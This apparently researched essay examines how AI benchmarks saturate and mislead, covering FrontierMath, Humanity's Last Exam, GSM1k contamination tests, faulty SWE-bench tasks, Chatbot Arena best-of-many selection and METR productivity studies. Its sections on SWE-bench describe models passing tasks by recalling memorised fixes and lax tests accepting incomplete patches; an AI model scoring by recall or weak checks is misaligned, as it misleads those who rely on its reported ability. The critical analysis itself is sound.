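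Early versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention that OpenAI had funded it. A new version acknowledged this on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3. Most people learned of the funding in January 2025, when some of the mathematicians complained that nobody had told them. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI should have been more open. He said that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

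Even if OpenAI kept that promise, its access weakened the test, because the company could still use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Other companies did not have the same opportunity.

In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, to FrontierMath. The best model at launch solved about 5% of them. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on these and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. It also reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%.

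The 5% and 97.6% scores come from slightly different versions of the test, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. Having seven fewer problems cannot raise the number of correct answers from two or three to about 42. The corrections may have made a score near 100% possible, though, because a solver who answers correctly loses a point whenever the answer key is wrong. Low scores on the original version probably understated the models' ability somewhat.

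OpenAI's access to the problems is a more serious reason to doubt Astra's score, and the best evidence against that doubt is a competitor's result. OpenAI's launch post lists a FrontierMath score of 83% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, although TNW reports that this figure first read 87.8% and then 78%. Anthropic had not commissioned the problems, so if its model could solve most of them, Astra probably did not need inside knowledge to do well. Such knowledge could still account for a few points of Astra's lead.

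### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 as a final test of academic knowledge. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions on subjects from ancient languages to bird anatomy. The organisers tested each candidate question on leading models and generally kept only those the models got wrong. The best models scored below 10% at launch.

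This filter guarantees a low starting score, as Press recommends, but it also selects for questions with wrong official answers, because every good model will appear to fail them. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology questions in July 2025 and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's organisers put the share at about 18%. With this many disputed answers, scores on the affected subjects could stop rising well below 100%, and people might mistake that ceiling for a limit on what AI knows. By November 2025, Google reported a score of 37.5% on the exam for Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

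### Whether benchmarks really wear out faster

The time benchmarks last has shortened less than people often suggest. Models passed the human score on GLUE about 14 months after its release, and they saturated FrontierMath's Tier 4 in about the same time. But the best score rose by about 18 points on GLUE in that time and by more than 90 on Tier 4. ARC-AGI-3 started with scores below 1% and lasted less than half as long.

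Points on different tests are not equivalent, so these figures can't be turned into a rate of progress. They do show that a very low starting score no longer delays saturation for long. ARC-AGI-3 met Press's recommendation in March, and by September the top score on one harness was close to the maximum.

### Solved tasks and exhausted tests

A saturated score can mean that AI has mastered the task, or only that it can answer one particular kind of question. Akhtar and colleagues regard the first as real progress and the second as a reason to revise the test. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

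Varying the questions is one way to look for it. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. They presented each question in 24 ways, for example by rewording it, adding stray characters or changing the examples that came with it. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

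Consistency rose closely with accuracy. On film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, consistency was between 81% and 94%. If the models had answered each version independently with the same accuracy, it would have been between 33% and 54%. Some of this gap is to be expected, because a model that answers one wording correctly will usually answer the others correctly too. But the pattern supports the view that models near the top of an easy benchmark have learned more than the exact questions. It also fits WinoWhat, in which models scoring well below the maximum did worse on reworded questions.

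The same study showed that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two OpenAI models were within one point of each other in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The researchers tested no closed commercial models and made only mild changes to the questions.

Another way is to see whether a system can do related work outside the test. For mathematics, the evidence is now considerable. In the Estonian radio commentary *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, Port recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's AI, and several independent mathematicians confirmed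 it. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each problem, but neither solution has yet passed its two-year review.

Leaked answers can't explain these results, because no answers existed beforehand. The results make it much more likely that the FrontierMath scores reflect real mathematical ability. They don't show how much a single model can do by itself, since one took enormous computing power and the other took six weeks of work with an expert who supplied the original strategy.

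In November 2026, however, the Swedish company Unizen AI announced a score of 79.86 out of 100 on ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks intended to measure skills that a superintelligent AI would need. The score was higher than those of all 18 combinations of models and software in the benchmark's own paper. Unizen's program ran on a laptop for about 20 cents. It used no language model, did not read the instructions and relied on formulas that the company had prepared for each task. The company scored itself on the public tasks, so the result is unofficial. If the result is right, a program with almost no general ability can beat leading models on a test of superintelligence, provided that people can study the tasks beforehand.

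ARC-AGI-3 is harder to exhaust in that way because its scored games are not public. Astra had to work out the rules as it played, and it kept notes on objects, positions and plans in its own shorthand. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. The narrow task of learning a small, predictable game without instructions seems to be solved, at least when the model can keep its reasoning.

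ARC Prize does not claim more than that, and it had said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Other tests from the same week support this caution. TNW reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got the same overall score as its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, and had become worse at banking support and at reasoning over long texts. Zvi, in *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter, similarly found the model more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

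ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself. OpenAI has proposed a measure that has no questions to run out of. According to Zvi, it has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using this to follow progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of n words:

exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)), summed over i = 1, …, n

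A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Perplexity can keep falling until it reaches the real unpredictability of the text, which nobody knows exactly. A benchmark based on it would still need to specify in advance which text to use and how a program should divide it into words, because both affect the result. The text must also be absent from the training data. A fall from 8 to 7 would show that a model predicts text better, but not which tasks it had learned to do.

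## What goes wrong when scores are used as claims of progress, 2021 to 2026

A benchmark can mislead people long before it is saturated. Companies announce new models with tables of scores, and a reader who treats a score as proof of progress assumes that the model had not seen the questions, the answer key is right, the company did not hide its worse attempts, and the test measures what the announcement claims. The table cannot show any of this. Since 2021, researchers have checked each assumption and found faults in all of them, though some change scores much more than others.

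### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By June 2024 the top models solved over 95% of its test problems. The problems and their solutions are on the web, so models may have been trained on them, and some people suspected that the high scores came from memorization.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this suspicion by writing a new set of problems, much as Recht's team had done for ImageNet. The researchers, who worked at Scale AI, called the new set GSM1k and built it in four steps:

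1. Annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a requested number of arithmetic steps. They did not use language models.
2. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed.
3. Reviewers audited the remaining problems, leaving 1,375 of the original 2,108.
4. The researchers removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, since models find big numbers harder. This left 1,205.

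A new test is useful only if it is as hard as the old one, so the researchers compared the two. They showed people four GSM8k problems and one new problem and paid them for identifying the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In another trial, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. The new problems were therefore about as hard as the old ones, or slightly easier.

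The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. At 70% accuracy, the standard error on 1,205 problems is about 1.3 points, so chance can't explain an 8-point gap, though it could explain a gap of one or two points. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The strongest models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, barely dropped, and some Claude models did slightly better.

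The strongest models' scores may have held up because their makers removed test problems from the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic that having seen the problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models whose scores dropped could do more than recite answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

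The researchers also checked whether the models that dropped most were the ones most familiar with the old test. For each model they calculated

(1/c) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the xᵢ are the successive pieces of a test problem's text and c is its number of characters. A model that has seen the text before should find it more probable, which gives a higher value. Models with higher values did tend to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the relationship stronger.

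Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because several models did not fit the pattern. One of the models with the largest drops did not assign the test text an especially high probability. The Llemma models did, but their scores hardly dropped, even though their public training data contains a few of the test problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems or had chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8k scores. Choosing versions this way is the adaptive overfitting that Kaggle's private leaderboards guard against.

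These results cover models available up to July 2024 on one fairly easy test. A model that can do school arithmetic gains little from remembering the answers, but remembering them could raise its score much more on a test it would otherwise fail. The small drops on GSM1k therefore don't show that contamination is harmless elsewhere.

### Competitions as a remedy

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle argue that a published test can't be protected from contamination and that researchers should stop relying on such tests. They report that every major language model they had examined had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail.

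The holdout method estimates how well a model will do on more examples of a familiar kind. For a model trained on much of the internet, the more interesting question is how it handles a problem unlike any it has seen. A problem can be used to test this only once, so Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a company's server. By this rule, GSM1k leaked when Zhang's team first tested a commercial model on it.

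They recommend competitions in which thousands of teams face the same new problem at the same time. The organisers can go further and use answers that do not exist while the teams are working:

- In a 2023 contest on the functions of proteins, 1,625 teams made predictions about proteins that no laboratory had yet characterised. The organisers scored them months later, as biologists published results.
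- For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international group of mathematicians wrote new problems.
- The Konwinski Prize, a contest in repairing software, froze the entries for three months and then tested them on faults that people had reported in the meantime.

This is a good remedy for contamination, but it is hard to carry out. The paper gives examples of answers leaking from new data. In a contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrial life, the organisers added artificial signals to real recordings from a radio telescope. They matched the averages carefully but stored the two kinds of signal with different numerical precision, and the tiny rounding differences revealed which recordings contained artificial signals. The files' timestamps also revealed the answers. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data.

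Competitions also leave out many of the models people most want to compare. As with the ARC Prize, the owners of the leading commercial models don't normally hand them over to run on Kaggle's machines.

A new test every year also makes progress harder to measure, as the PASCAL VOC organisers had already found. Sculley and colleagues accept this drawback. They think that when researchers must choose between reproducible results and protection from leaks, they should choose protection from leaks. This choice suits someone who wants to know which system is best this month, but is less helpful to two people betting on a score in 2030, who need some assurance that the 2030 problems will be no easier than today's.

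Kaggle's staff have an interest in promoting competitions, and Google, which owns Kaggle, as the paper acknowledges, sells models. But their argument doesn't depend on trusting them, because a model could not have memorised a protein's function before biologists discovered it.

### SWE-bench and its faulty questions

New questions can still be bad, and SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark released in 2023, shows how much this can matter. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. When a user of one of these projects reports a fault (an "issue"), a programmer can propose a change to the code (a "pull request"), and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

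Each SWE-bench task uses an issue that somebody has already fixed. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, or patch. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some failed before the human fix and must now pass, while the rest passed before it and must still pass, to check that the patch has not broken anything. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

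Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, and many of the tests are unsuitable for judging a different one. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept the 500 that seemed fair. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of new model announcements.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting its scores in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

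| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the model must change a tool that draws diagrams of programs so that it reads a certain kind of annotation. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another task, the programmer had fixed three issues at once, and the model is tested on all three but told about only one.

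The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not among all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The audited tasks were ones that o3 kept failing, so unfair tests were bound to be common among them. The 82 faulty tasks OpenAI found make up 16% of the full benchmark. It did not audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 reliably solved. Their tests must therefore accept at least some solutions, but they may accept wrong ones too. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best model was already close to that.

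Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record score had risen in six months.

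To look for more signs of exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini wrote out details of the description and the exact fix.

This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered or compare each model's scores on remembered and unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real programming is therefore stronger than its evidence.

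OpenAI also sells models that compete with Anthropic's, which had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI may therefore have had a commercial reason to withdraw from the benchmark. But it had helped to make the benchmark, published examples that others could check, and included its own model among the contaminated ones. Epoch AI, an outside evaluator, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

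OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Both percentages are shares of the whole set, so they are comparable with the 16% for SWE-bench Verified, not the 59.4%.

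Models can pass some of the broken tasks, so the audit doesn't mean that they were being denied a third of the marks. If all 200 broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 72.6%, yet one scored 80.3%. That model passed about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count of broken tasks. Some faults make a task too easy. The engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

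Tests for programming tasks can lower scores by being too strict or raise them by being too lax, so a published score is hard to correct afterwards. ImageNet and FrontierMath also turned out to have many wrong answers, but each could be corrected by replacing a single label or number. A programming task can have many correct solutions, and the tests have to accept all of them.

### Choosing the best of many versions

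Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, avoids fixed answers altogether. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisation behind it, now called LMArena, turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with score A beats a model with score B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. Because visitors keep asking new questions, no company can memorise the answers.

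Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests and found another way to raise a score. The site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best result raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 20 identical versions with 2,000 votes each, against opponents of similar strength:

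1. The standard error of each version's share of the votes is √(0.5 × 0.5/2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. Near 50%, this corresponds to about 7.8 points on the Arena scale.
2. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle.
3. The best version therefore scores about 14.5 points above its true level, by luck alone. With 27 versions the figure is about 15.5.

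*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the study, disputes a simulated gain of 100 points from testing 20 versions. It describes the real effect as negligible and about a tenth of the size claimed. The calculation above supports the reply on the size of the effect, since luck could produce a 100-point gain only if each version had about 40 votes. A 15-point lead means winning only 52% of votes, but when the leading models are close, a gain of that size can change their order on a public ranking.

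LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias "vanishes rapidly" because visitors keep voting after the release. That is true of bias that comes from luck. If 18,000 new votes are added to the original 2,000, only a tenth of the 15 points remains. But journalists write about a ranking in the first days, when the bias is largest.

New votes also can't remove a real difference between versions. If a company tests 27 versions that differ in style and chooses the one that visitors like best, that version will keep winning. According to The Decoder, LMArena regards this as a benefit, since testing helps companies make models that people prefer. That view is reasonable if the score is presented as a measure of what visitors prefer, but the score is misleading if a company presents it as evidence that its model reasons better or knows more.

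The Llama 4 case had a simpler fault. In April 2025 Meta's model Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard, and people who downloaded it were puzzled that it seemed worse than lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, attributes this to Meta entering a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". More votes would not have corrected the score, because the votes were for a model the public could not use. An LMArena policy updated in September 2025 limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

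Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to the site's data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with published weights together received about 30%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Visitors' new questions are evidently similar enough to earlier ones that training on those helps.

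Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely the site showed its models. They disclose this and that they entered private versions to measure the advantage. They asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena rejected the study's conclusions but promised to state openly that every company may test several versions and to mark retired models clearly. Publicizing the policy makes access fairer but does not stop companies from choosing their best result.

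Unlike Baidu in 2015, the companies on the Arena broke no rule. If LMArena had declared a limit in advance and required every result to be published, readers could have worked out how much of a score might be luck.

### Tests of "general" ability

A company can report an honest score on sound, secret questions and still claim too much for it. In the position paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues criticised researchers' habit of treating top scores on a few influential benchmarks as progress towards flexible, general AI. They argue that these benchmarks lack construct validity as measures of anything so broad.

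Adding more tasks doesn't by itself make a benchmark a test of general ability, because somebody still has to choose them. The designer would also need to explain what the full range of tasks is and why the chosen ones represent it. A narrower claim, such as that a system classifies ImageNet's photographs well, doesn't need that explanation.

Systems that do well on one broad test often do well on others, which makes benchmarks useful for ranking. Defenders of benchmarks usually infer that the tests have something in common, but the correlation doesn't show what that is. It could be general ability, model size, or practice at the kind of questions used in benchmarks.

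*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts a method from psychology to check whether 56 AI benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to. Two tests of the same ability should give similar rankings (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). If a test labelled "reasoning" agrees more closely with a vocabulary test than with other reasoning tests, the label is probably wrong, even if every question on the test is fair.

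*Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to examine how carefully designers deal with this problem. It warns that weak links between a task and the ability it is supposed to represent can lead to poorly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and badly founded policy. The reviewers published a checklist that can help designers define terms such as "reasoning" before they collect questions, which gives critics a specific definition to dispute. Designers still need further evidence to show that a score predicts anything outside the test.

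### Whether maintainers would accept the code

METR collected such evidence for SWE-bench Verified. Readers could easily take a score of 60% to mean that a model can deal with 60% of the issues in real projects. To test this, METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review patches as they would in their normal work. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR mixed in 47 patches by human programmers without telling the maintainers which were which.

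The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had accepted all of them years before. METR used this figure to adjust for differences between reviewers. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored a project's conventions, but others broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

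METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap, because METR did not include the uncertainty in the human figure. That figure, 68%, is based on 47 patches, so its 95% range runs from about 54% to 82%. Over that range, the gap would be between about 17 and 30 points, which is still large.

OpenAI's audit found tests that were too strict, while METR found tests that were too lenient. A benchmark can have both faults, in different tasks. The two findings are harder to reconcile on how often the tests reject good work. METR showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a good patch in only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The maintainers also rejected many patches for style, and these may have included some that had failed because of an unfair test.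 OpenAI's examples came from other projects, and it counted unfair tests whether or not a particular patch deserved to pass.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after the maintainers comment. Better instructions might have fixed many of the faults in style. The newest model in the study was from September 2025, and later ones may do better. METR also found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. Among models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4 points with a standard error of 12, which is no evidence either way.

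### Whether developers work faster

Acceptable code is useful to a programmer only if getting it from a model takes less time than writing it. METR studied this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025, when the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

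This result became well known, and later evidence has weakened it. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

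Both of the later ranges include no change. METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so their recorded times were of little use.

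*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for METR's explanation in the same data. AI saved about 6% of the time across all tasks, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving before they knew whether they could use AI. If the tasks developers held back were mostly of this kind, the study underestimated the benefit.

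The two studies can't show how a given rise in SWE-bench scores affects a programmer's daily work. The first suggests that a model that solves half of a benchmark's tasks could still slow down an expert who knew the project well. The second suggests that this had probably stopped being true within a year, but it gives no dependable figure for the improvement. One of the designs METR is now considering would give developers fixed tasks to complete with or without AI. Developers could no longer hold tasks back, but METR would again be measuring their performance on work that somebody else had chosen.
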